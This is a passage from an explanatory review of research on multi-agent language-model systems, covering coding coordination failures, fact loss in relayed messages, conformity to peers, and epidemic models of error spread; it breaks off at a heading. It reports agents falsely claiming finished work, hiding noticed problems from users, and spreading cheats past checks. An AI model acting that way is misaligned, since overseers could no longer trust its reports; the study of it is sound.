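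Two agents can agree on who will edit which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one case, they never discussed which parameter values to use, and the merged program failed. The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One announced a new check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it finished, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner had no access to those files, so it couldn't check the report. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions.

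In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds a feature that could fail. But if the features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, four agents would succeed 47% of the time, so poor coordination probably explains the rest of the drop.

Newer models still have trouble working in parallel. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), one agent with both requirements and the official tests succeeded on 96% of tasks with open-weight models. Two agents working at the same time, each with only its own requirement, succeeded on 32%, even though they could run the tests. Taking turns raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 16% to 54% on a group of tasks that the paper calls contradictory. The second agent can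 then read the first one's finished code instead of relying on a description of it, but the agents lose the time that parallel work would have saved.

A good division of labour can keep that saving. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes Co-Coder, a system that splits a project according to how closely its parts depend on one another. On one set of projects, it passed 68.1% of tests on average, compared with 56.8% for agents working in sequence. It also took 45% less time and cost 28% less. Simply giving agents different files cost 44% more than working in sequence and raised the pass rate by less than one percentage point, because the agents wrote parts that didn't fit together and had to redo them.

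## What is lost when a message is passed on

In *CooperBench*, an agent that had only its partner's report couldn't check it against the partner's code. In a relay, every agent after the first is in that position. Each one reads the previous agent's message, writes its own version and sends that on. If $m_0$ is the original message and $I$ is the instruction that every agent gets, then

$$m_{i+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, m_i).$$

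Only the first agent reads the original message, $m_0$. Everything the fifth agent knows about that message comes from the fourth agent's message or from its own weights.

When an agent passes a message on, it can drop a fact, alter it, or invent a new one. Suppose the first agent in the shop example writes that customers get their money back within 14 days. A later message may leave out the deadline, give it as 40 days, or add a false claim that customers need a receipt.

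A later agent can sometimes repair such damage if it knows the fact from pretraining or if the message contains the same information twice. For example, if the message gives a return deadline of 14 days and a return date of 15 March for an item delivered on 1 March, changing only one of these creates a contradiction that a careful reader could notice. But once a shop's own deadline has disappeared from the message, a later agent can only guess it, and it can't tell an invented receipt rule from a real one from the message alone.

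### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that each step keeps a given fact with probability 0.98, independently of everything else, and that no agent restores a lost fact. The probability that the fact survives $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ steps}) = 0.98^n,$$

which is 82% after 10 steps, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. Half of all facts are gone after about 34 steps. A complete message is more fragile than any single fact. If it contains 12 facts, the probability that all of them survive 10 steps is $0.98^{120}$, or about 9%.

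Real chains depart from this model in several ways. Deleting one sentence can remove three facts, so losses aren't independent. The sum of money in a headline is more likely to survive than a quotation in the fourth paragraph, so the probability isn't the same for every fact. An agent can't see what earlier agents left out, so a shortened message looks complete and the agent has no reason to ask for more. Agents occasionally correct a mistake, which the model rules out. Language models also tend to write in particular ways, and repeated rewriting pulls a text towards those styles.

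### Drift towards a favourite wording

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) measured how texts drift as language models pass them down a chain. The chains had 50 steps and used six models that are now old, among them GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They started from 20 texts written by people, and each chain was run five times. Every agent in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. After each step, programs measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. None of these measures shows whether the text is still true, so the study matters mainly as a forerunner of the later work on facts.

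For each property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value at the start:

$$x_{50} = a + s\,x_0.$$

If $s$ is between 0 and 1, applying the line again and again leads to the same value from any starting point,

$$x^* = \frac{a}{1-s},$$

which they call the attractor. Its strength is $1-s$, and at a strength of 1 the starting text makes no difference to the end. To take invented numbers, suppose that $a = 60$ words and $s = 0.25$. A text of 40 words then grows to 70, a text of 200 words shrinks to 110, and both are on their way to 80.

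The fitted lines had an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The attractors were strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero. They were also stronger for less constrained tasks, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. The effect of one step did not reliably predict the effect of many. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

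### A hundred translations

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, translate English texts into another language and back 100 times to see what happened to the facts. The texts were news articles, book summaries and film scripts of 100 to 200 words. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each new English version into individual claims and checked them against the original. This measure, called FActScore, detects altered and invented facts but not omitted ones.

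One chain that went through Thai began with a story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. After fifty, the bus received the $50,000 as compensation, and there had been an explosion. After a hundred, the compensation went to a small car. Nothing in the last version indicates that there was ever a lorry, so no later agent could have recovered the original story.

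On the news articles, accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models had seen much less Thai in training. In the most complicated chains, each round went through four other languages and used two models in random order. After ten rounds, or fifty translations, only 5% of the claims were still correct. After another ninety rounds, the score was still 4%. It would have been practically zero if each translation had continued to lose about 6% of the remaining correct claims, the average over the first ten rounds.

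Rephrasing in English also distorted the facts, so translation wasn't the only cause. Mohamed and colleagues slowed the loss with a stricter prompt or a lower temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stayed level, presumably because the text now came back from each round unchanged. They conclude that some distortion is unavoidable, but they tested only small models.

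### What survives a hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 steps with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated each chain 100 times. They told every agent to share "the important parts" of the text with the next one, which meant leaving some of it out. The main experiment used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on its libraries. The researchers had marked 26 facts in it.

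On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts were left at the end, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off at around nine. The simple model can't produce this curve. Each step would have to keep about 95% of the facts to leave nine after 20 steps, and at that rate almost none would be left after 100. A mixture makes more sense, with some facts almost permanent and others disappearing at once. The name of the city survived in every chain, but only 35% of the dates and 30% of the vote counts did. Half of the hedges and attributed claims were gone after a single step.

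A final agent then rewrote the text for a human reader. The number of facts barely changed (8.7 before and 8.8 after), as one would expect if the model no longer had access to the missing facts.

Ghafouri and Ferrara worry that a claim may lose its hedge as it is passed on, so that readers take a guess for a certainty. In the article, a councilman thinks the budget is likely to increase, and a later version could state this as a fact. However, their second experiment found that certainty can also decrease. It used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"). All ten ended up near 4.4 on a 0-to-10 scale of certainty, as the tentative versions became more certain and the overconfident ones less so. This is an attractor in the sense of Perez and colleagues. It does harm even without exaggeration, because someone who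 reads only the last message can hardly tell whether the source was guessing or sure.

The researchers also asked people to read either an original text or one that had been passed along a chain, with about 200 participants for each kind. On four factual questions about the library article, readers of the original gave correct answers 81% of the time, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Almost nobody in the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or who had voted against it, presumably because the text no longer mentioned either.

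The abstract combines results from different texts when it says that people found relayed content more credible and polished but recalled fewer facts from it. Readers rated the relayed library article less informative than the original (2.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). The increases in credibility were for the sweetener texts, from 3.8 to 4.4 for a tentative version and from 3.4 to 4.3 for an assertive one. Ghafouri and Ferrara had written these originals to sound unusually unsure or unusually sure, so almost any moderate rewrite might have seemed more credible. They report no ratings of polish. The experiments therefore make it plausible, but don't show, that a relay makes an ordinary text more convincing while removing its facts.

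### Message formats and weak models

If an instruction to share the important parts leads to heavy losses, an instruction to share everything might prevent them. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested this with invented work briefs, each containing 12 facts such as who owns a ticket, a deadline or a forbidden step. Each agent in a chain of six had to pass on the complete brief in one of five formats:

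- free prose
- careful prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exactly as they are
- JSON, a data format with labelled fields, here always the same six
- triples, which are lines with a subject, a relation and an object
- key–value lines, in which the model chooses its own label for each fact

To measure the loss, a strong model answered 12 questions using only the relayed message, and a program compared its answers with the facts.

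When the agents ran on a strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six steps in every format. Most of the loss happened in the first step, when the model converted the brief into the format. Giving each agent some analysis to do before it passed the brief on made the messages 24% to 53% longer, but changed the share of surviving facts by less than two percentage points.

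With a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the format mattered a lot. The share of facts that survived six steps ranged from 61% with triples to 82% with careful prose. Zeng also checked the messages without a judge model, using a program that searched for each fact's exact wording. The table shows the percentage of facts the program found in the small model's messages.

| Format | After 1 step | After 6 steps |
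|---|---|---|
| Careful prose | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| Free prose | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| JSON | 84.2 | 80.0 |
| Triples | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| Key–value lines | 72.5 | 59.3 |

JSON cost the small model many facts at the start but very few afterwards. Describing this takes two numbers, the share $a$ of facts that survive the first step and the share $r$ that each later step keeps:

$$\text{share surviving } n \text{ steps} = a\,r^{\,n-1}.$$

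When measured by the questions, $a$ was 0.80 for JSON and 0.96 for careful prose, while $r$ comes to about 0.99 for JSON and 0.97 for careful prose. If those rates continued, JSON would overtake careful prose around the tenth step, though Zeng points out that this goes beyond what the experiment measured.

Zeng's explanation is that fixed fields give every fact a permanent place, while the labels in key–value lines can change between messages. But the experiment tested only one fixed-field format, JSON, which may instead have helped because models see a lot of it in pretraining. The claim that capability determines how much the format matters rests on just two models, which differ in much more than size. Still, it suggests that a sensible rule for mixed chains is to use the format that suits the weakest model. If all the models are strong, careful prose is enough. It kept every fact in the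 strong model's chains and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON.

### Errors that stay and errors that go

A model that copies messages faithfully should also copy their errors. To test this, Zeng replaced the name of a person in the brief with another plausible name after the third step, then let the chain continue both with and without the change. The wrong name was still there at the sixth step in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. In the unchanged versions, the right name survived in 86% to 100%. The change did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts. JSON preserved the wrong name about as well as the right one, so a rigid format does not correct errors.

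But nothing else in the brief contradicted the new name, so even a perfect reader couldn't have noticed the error. Zeng made this change only in the small model's chains. The strong model copies so well that it would probably have passed on the wrong name too, but the experiment doesn't show this. It also doesn't show what happens to an error that conflicts with the rest of the message, or one that other facts depend on.

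Correction is possible when an agent has another source for the fact. In June 2026, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, reported on 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten well-known topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the evidence doesn't support. These chains weren't pure relays, because each agent saw the original request $q$ and all earlier answers:

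$$o_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{i-1}).$$

The agents could also draw on what they knew about the topic from pretraining.

In the chains of three agents, the average hallucination score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first agent's answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. To see why both fell, Jamshidi and colleagues matched the claims in each answer with those in the next. The next agent corrected the claim in 35% of cases and made a false claim less wrong in 19%. It kept the error in 21% and made it worse in 7%. In 4% it spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. It deleted the claim in another 11%, so part of the drop in the hallucination score came from saying less.

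Part of the effect may also have come from a change of model. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 seems always to have written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, since the average scores reported for GPT-5.3 and LLaMA are identical to those for the first and third positions. A further test varied the order. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it wrote first. Having earlier answers does seem to help, but probably by less than the main experiment's scores suggest.

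These results fit with Zeng's. A model can use its training to correct an error about photosynthesis, but not an error about who owns a ticket in an invented company. Much of what agents need to tell one another at work is also missing from their training, such as which test failed or what a customer asked for. If each agent writes to several others, an error in these details could also multiply.

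### The effect of the instruction

Losses range from almost none in Zeng's chains with a strong model to nearly every correct claim in the most complicated translation chains. The models and tasks differed, but the prompts may also explain some of the gap. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that when the prompts in experiments with groups of language models tell the agents how to behave, the outcome may show only that they follow instructions. The paper reviews 576 simulations, and the models it used as reviewers judged that about half of the prompts steered the agents towards a result.

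One test case in *The PIMMUR Principles* is a telephone game with 15 agents that Liu and others published in 2025. They told the agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the replication left out this phrase, the messages moved away from the original significantly faster, so the high fidelity in the earlier experiment was at least partly a product of the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* also reports that agents without the phrase did not differ significantly from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. This is weak evidence that the two groups behave alike, because the estimated difference between them (0.044, p = 0.079) was larger than a difference the paper counts as real (0.011).

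The same objection applies in the opposite direction to Ghafouri and Ferrara. Their chains measure what is left after a model picks out the important parts 100 times in a row, not a natural rate of loss for messages between agents. Zeng's near-perfect score doesn't measure such a rate either, because every agent was told to pass on everything. There is probably no rate of loss that is independent of the instructions agents are given.

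This matters most for research that uses language models as stand-ins for people, the paper's main target. The paper explicitly exempts studies of how groups of machines behave. Someone who builds a system of agents can change the prompt like any other setting, and it is encouraging that one sentence about accuracy can prevent much of the loss.

But many agents can't just copy a message, because their job is to shorten it or turn it into something else. Zeng cites a study by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegated work, and suggests that losses on this scale occur when agents transform the content. Each agent then has to guess what later readers will need without having seen the original work. Sending the original along with each new version would let any agent check one against the other. However, this takes up context at every step,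 and none of these experiments measured how much loss this would prevent.

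## How agents respond to wrong information from others

An agent at the end of a relay may receive a wrong deadline, and a student may get a false explanation from its teacher. Agents can't learn from others if they ignore what others say, but they also pick up others' mistakes if they believe everything.

To study this, researchers have an agent answer a question alone, show it other agents' answers, and let it answer again. A harmful revision changes a right answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision changes a wrong answer to a right one. Suppose three agents each get 60 of 100 questions right alone and then read their peers' answers. The counts are invented:

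| Agent | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its peers | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Sometimes follows them | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Follows them readily | 24 | 24 | 60 |

All three agents end with 60% accuracy, but the third changed 24 of its 60 right answers to wrong ones (40%) and corrected 24 of its 40 wrong answers (60%). With less accurate peers, its score would fall, while the first agent's would stay at 60%.

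Let $p$ be the share of questions that an agent gets right alone, $h$ the share of those right answers that it then loses, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Reading its peers' answers changes its accuracy by

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,h.$$

An agent that is right 90% of the time therefore needs $b$ to be nine times $h$ just to break even.

### When all the peers agree

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both kinds of revision with four small open-weight models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone. The prompt then listed the answers of six made-up peers, in lines like "Mary: I go with (B)", and the model answered again with its first answer still in its context.

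In the divided condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one. The table shows revision rates in percent.

| Model | Harmful, peers divided | Harmful, all wrong | Beneficial, peers divided | Beneficial, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
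| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. When peers were unanimously wrong, the rate at which models changed right answers to wrong ones rose by 47 points, while unanimously right peers raised the rate of changes from wrong to right by only 19 points.

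The baseline explains part of this difference. In the divided group, the right answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, so moving to six votes for the right answer is a smaller change than moving to six votes for a single wrong one. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong are probably also harder. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, and unanimity raised beneficial revision more than harmful revision for Mistral.

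A larger study, Hussain and Nielbo's *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026), found models easier to correct than to mislead. It tested 23 open-weight models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions with no options to choose from). When four peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models lost 25%, 59% and 82% of their right answers, respectively. When four peers unanimously gave the right answer, the models corrected 60%, 70% and 94% of their wrong ones. The two studies used different models, questions and baselines, and Hussain and Nielbo didn't show the models their first answers, so it is still unclear whether models are generally easier to correct or to mislead.

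Hussain and Nielbo also varied what the peers said. The next table shows conformity, measured as the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
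| Four wrong, with a brief reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Replacing one of four wrong peers with a right one reduced conformity on all three sets. Conformity barely changed when the fourth peer instead gave a different wrong answer, so the reduction came from the right answer rather than from disagreement alone. Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. Giving a brief reason added little to their persuasiveness, but the reason was a stock phrase about "the standard interpretation", so the result doesn't show how models respond to a real argument.

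Some of the correct answers that models abandoned were lucky guesses, which there was no reason to keep. To exclude most of these, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that models had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave wrong answers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

On MMLU, conformity ranged from 1.8% for Yi-1.5-34B to 83.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and was unrelated to the number of active parameters. It was much lower in subjects the models knew well ($r = -0.92$ across the 57 subjects).

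Peers can also do harm by moving a model from one wrong answer to another, which neither kind of revision includes. In Qu and colleagues' study, when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 57% of the models' initially wrong answers changed to that one. This removes disagreement that might have alerted someone to the error, even though the model's score stays the same.

### Job titles, credentials and shared identity

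Models also respond to labels that are irrelevant to the question. Qu and colleagues gave one of the six peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director". When the peers were divided, the title raised the rate of harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the rate of beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%, a much smaller effect than that of unanimity among the peers.

Qu and colleagues also increased the number of titled peers from one to five and had the untitled peers give the opposite answer. The models moved towards the titled peers' answer more often, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. The researchers attribute the rise to authority, but the votes for that answer also went from one to five out of six, so the increase might have been just as large without any titles.

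*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks. Seven scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly alone, and only the peers' labels varied. The models adopted the wrong answer in 19.6% of cases when the prompt presented the peers as safety-audited or safety-aligned systems, and in 6.2% when it presented them as lacking that credential. The models had no way to check whether the credential was real.

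In the main experiment, the prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled each peer as a member of the same group or a different one. Conformity was 13.3% without labels. The table shows the conformity rates with labels, in percent.

| Groups in the prompt | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no further meaning | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
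| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 |

Even meaningless colours had a large effect, mainly because models discounted the other group. The models didn't discount humans significantly, perhaps because they treated the unlabelled "participants" in the baseline as human too.

Most of the published identity results are averages, but a few are for single models. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to peers from their own family than to unlabelled peers. Llama-3.2-3B was an outlier: it adopted the unlabelled peers' answer 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and it conformed less under every identity label. Excluding it raises the average increase for peers from a model's own group from 3.1–4.2 points to 3.8–4.6, depending on the kind of group.

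One correct peer from the other group could increase a model's conformity to wrong answers. Conformity rose to 21.4% when six peers from the model's own group were wrong and one from the other group was right, but it was almost unchanged, at 16.4%, when the correct peer came from the model's own group. Without group labels, one correct peer had no clear effect on average, but the effect varied by model. Conformity rose by 9.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, and fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points for each of the four models with at least 27 billion parameters.

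Letting the models reason before answering halved their conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%. They still followed their own group more than the other group (8.1% against 5.6%, p = 0.001), although Soffer and colleagues conclude that group membership largely stops mattering, because neither rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. The experiment also doesn't show how the labels affect a model's willingness to change a wrong answer to a right one, but a model that discounts outsiders would presumably also miss their corrections.

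### Resistance at a price

Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of getting a model to think for itself rather than give in too easily, four with an added instruction and one with a dissenting peer. The model still had to answer immediately. Whenever a method clearly reduced harmful revision, it also reduced beneficial revision. The strongest method, an instruction to reconsider the question "on its own merits", cut harmful revision on MMLU by 7.9 points and beneficial revision by 15.3. To avoid this trade-off, Hussain and Nielbo wrote another instruction that allowed the model to change its answer only for a specific reason. It cut harmful revision by 4.9 points and beneficial revision by 10.7.

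Time to reason helped more, but only in subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. In these 20 MMLU subjects, harmful revision fell by 7.2 points and beneficial revision rose by 9.6. In the other 37, which depend mostly on recall, neither changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. They divided the subjects after seeing the general pattern, which makes the result less secure, but an independent rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

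In Qu and colleagues' smaller models, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when peers unanimously gave the right one. The model's reasoning from its first attempt stayed in its context, so a bad argument could lead it to keep a wrong answer.

### Why confidence is a weak filter

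Instead of making a model more stubborn, a system could let it revise freely and then undo the harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that this requires knowing whether the first answer was right. If $s$ is any signal available to the filter, then for answers that the model has changed,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid s) = P(\text{first answer right} \mid s).$$

This follows from the definition of a harmful revision. How well a filter can work therefore depends on how well $s$ indicates that the first answer was right.

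Hu tested how well a model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its answers, and its internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones. Each signal was scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A classifier given the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance at recognising harmful revisions (0.46).

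A filter set to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it blocks 95 of 100 harmful revisions and 80 of 100 beneficial ones. The system then ends up with 15 more right answers than it would without the filter. If there were 200 beneficial revisions and the filter blocked 160, the system would end up with 65 fewer. Filtering by confidence can therefore be worthwhile when peers do more harm than good, but someone has to know that they do.

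Hu also tried to make a model rely more on its own answers by changing its internal activity along a direction associated with correct answers. Within the range that might be usable in practice, this did not usefully separate harmful revisions from beneficial ones. Stronger changes reduced both.

The results may slightly overstate the harm from filtering. Hu counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong, and blocking such a change does no harm. Most of the models were also small, although a 72-billion-parameter model reached only 0.81 on one set of questions and 0.67 on another. The peers in these tests supplied only their answers and sometimes their average confidence. A filter that could check an argument or look up a source would have better information for judging those answers.

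Adding information before the model revises its answer is therefore more promising. In Hu's experiments, peers that all gave the same wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed group did, so showing a model varied answers is safer than showing it several copies of one answer.

### Advice that an agent can try out

In all these experiments, the peers' answers came from a script, and the model could only reason about them. A student agent can often check a teacher's advice, for example by making a recommended change to a program and running the tests.

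The closest evidence concerns bad advice from users. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks that agents had to solve with tools. The agents could test the suggestion, but it still lowered their scores. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 67.9% to 61.7%. On repairs from SWE-bench Verified, all five models lost between 7 and 17 points.

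Testing limited the damage from bad suggestions. Agents that Wu and colleagues told to always follow the bad suggestion still solved between 50.2% and 60.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because running the tests revealed mistakes that the agents could then correct. Agents tended to accept the suggestion early in failed runs, while in successful runs they either rejected it immediately or did so later, as their tools returned more evidence.

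Agents sometimes recognised bad advice but did not challenge or reject it. In a simulated customer-service test, three Gemini models noted a problem with the user's suggestion in their private reasoning in about 92% of runs. In 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, they never told the user. The agents that Robinson and colleagues tested with a malicious adviser also rated its advice poorly but still followed it.

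Agents that check their work can still miss errors or fail to fix them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten command-line agents checked 99.5% of their finished attempts, but the checks missed many errors. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agents repaired it only 49% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

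A teacher can help by being specific. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), telling a coding agent once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of insisting that something was wrong. But the teacher needs to see the test results, because models that only reviewed a finished program barely beat chance at judging it.

### What carries over to teaching

The quizzes differ from teaching because the model already has an answer when it meets its peers, while a student often has none. Of the three question sets, SimpleQA comes closest to the student's situation. The models could answer only 9% of its questions alone, and they accepted nearly every correction and most of the errors. Such deference is reasonable for a student with no evidence of its own, but it also means that a misaligned teacher would meet little resistance on an unfamiliar subject.

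By trying the advice, the student gets evidence it couldn't have produced by thinking. The result of a test doesn't depend on how many peers agree or which group they belong to, so testing should let a student reject more bad advice without also rejecting good advice. Hussain and Nielbo predict this for tools in general but haven't tested it. Wu and colleagues' experiment can't confirm it, because it included no correct suggestions and so measured only the harm from bad advice. The advice also came from users, whom models are trained to obey, so another agent might have had less influence.

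Trials don't catch every error. A false warning can discourage trials, as it did with the green blocks in Colas and colleagues' games. A test also can't reveal a method of cheating on that same test, which is one reason a teammate's cheat can spread.

An experiment on teaching could use invented rules like those in Learn2Play Bench. Each student would first attempt a task alone, then receive advice from a live teacher. The advice would be true or false at random and given in the same tone, and only some students could test it before committing to an answer. Comparing how often each group revises after true advice and after false advice would show whether testing makes students more selective or just less likely to revise. Some of the false advice should be warnings, and some tests should carry a penalty, since students may skip those. The experiment would also need a group that tries again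 without advice, because Qu and colleagues' models changed 25% of their answers even when all six peers said they weren't sure.

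## How errors and rule-breaking spread through groups of agents

An agent that accepts a false claim may repeat it to everyone who reads its messages. Rewriting tends to degrade a message as it passes along a single chain, but in a group, one agent can pass a claim to several others and later hear it back from them, so the number of copies can grow. A trick for getting bad work past a check can spread in the same way.

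### A threshold for growth

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this process with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. It follows one false claim through a group. Each agent $i$ has a degree of belief $s_i(t)$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it states the claim or relies on it in round $t$. Two rates control how this changes:

- The transmission rate $\beta$ is the probability that one neighbour who holds the claim gets the agent to adopt it in a given round.
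- The correction rate $\delta$ is the probability that an agent who holds the claim drops it in a given round.

The network is a table $A$ of who reads whom, where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s messages and 0 if not. The update rule is

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_j \bigl(1-\beta a_{ij} s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term is belief retained from the previous round. In the second term, the product is the probability that no neighbour convinces agent $i$, so the square bracket is the probability that at least one does. The factor in front of the bracket limits this to the case where the agent doesn't yet believe the claim.

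While belief is still rare, the rule is approximately

$$s(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,s(t).$$

Over many rounds, belief then changes by a factor of about $1 - \delta + \beta\rho(A)$ per round, where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table. If every agent reads the same number of others, $\rho(A)$ is simply that number. The claim spreads at first if the factor is greater than 1, which means

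$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.3$. Five agents who all read one another have an eigenvalue of 4. Since $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ is more than 0.3, belief grows by 10% per round and doubles in about seven rounds. If the same five agents form a ring, in which each reads only its two neighbours, the eigenvalue is 2. Since $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ is less than 0.3, belief shrinks by 10% per round until the error dies out. Under the full update rule, belief in the fully connected group levels off at an average of about 22%, where corrections balance new adoptions.

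### Tests of the model

To estimate the two rates, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it in later rounds. The model fit the data closely, with correction rates between 0 and 0.025. Such low rates are to be expected, because a codeword isn't false and agents have no reason to correct it. But the experiment barely tests the threshold, because with almost no correction, nearly any network in which messages can circulate is above it.

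The condition fails for one of the networks, a one-way chain. Nothing an agent sends in such a chain comes back to it, so the eigenvalue is 0 and the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The condition describes growth that sustains itself over many rounds, and a codeword can spread through a short chain without such growth. Xie and colleagues call their threshold a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which uses a similar epidemic model, argues that the threshold has to be estimated for each deployment because repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift it.

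Xie and colleagues also tested six common software frameworks for building groups of agents. In one experiment, the first agent's instructions contained an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five frameworks every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did, even though some of the groups included a reviewer. But developers train models to follow their instructions, so this experiment is better evidence of how mistakes spread from whoever sets up the group than of how they spread from one of its members.

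When the researchers instead inserted a plainly stated falsehood into the messages, it rarely spread. Across general-knowledge questions, data analysis and multi-step maths, it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs for nearly every combination of framework and task. The exception was maths in the MetaGPT framework, at 46.7%. Disguised falsehoods reached the final product far more often, so the transmission rate depends on the claim as well as on the agents and the network.

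How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two of the frameworks, a manager agent directs several workers. In both, an error planted with the manager infected the whole group, while an error planted with a worker had average infection rates of only 10% and 16%.

### Fewer links

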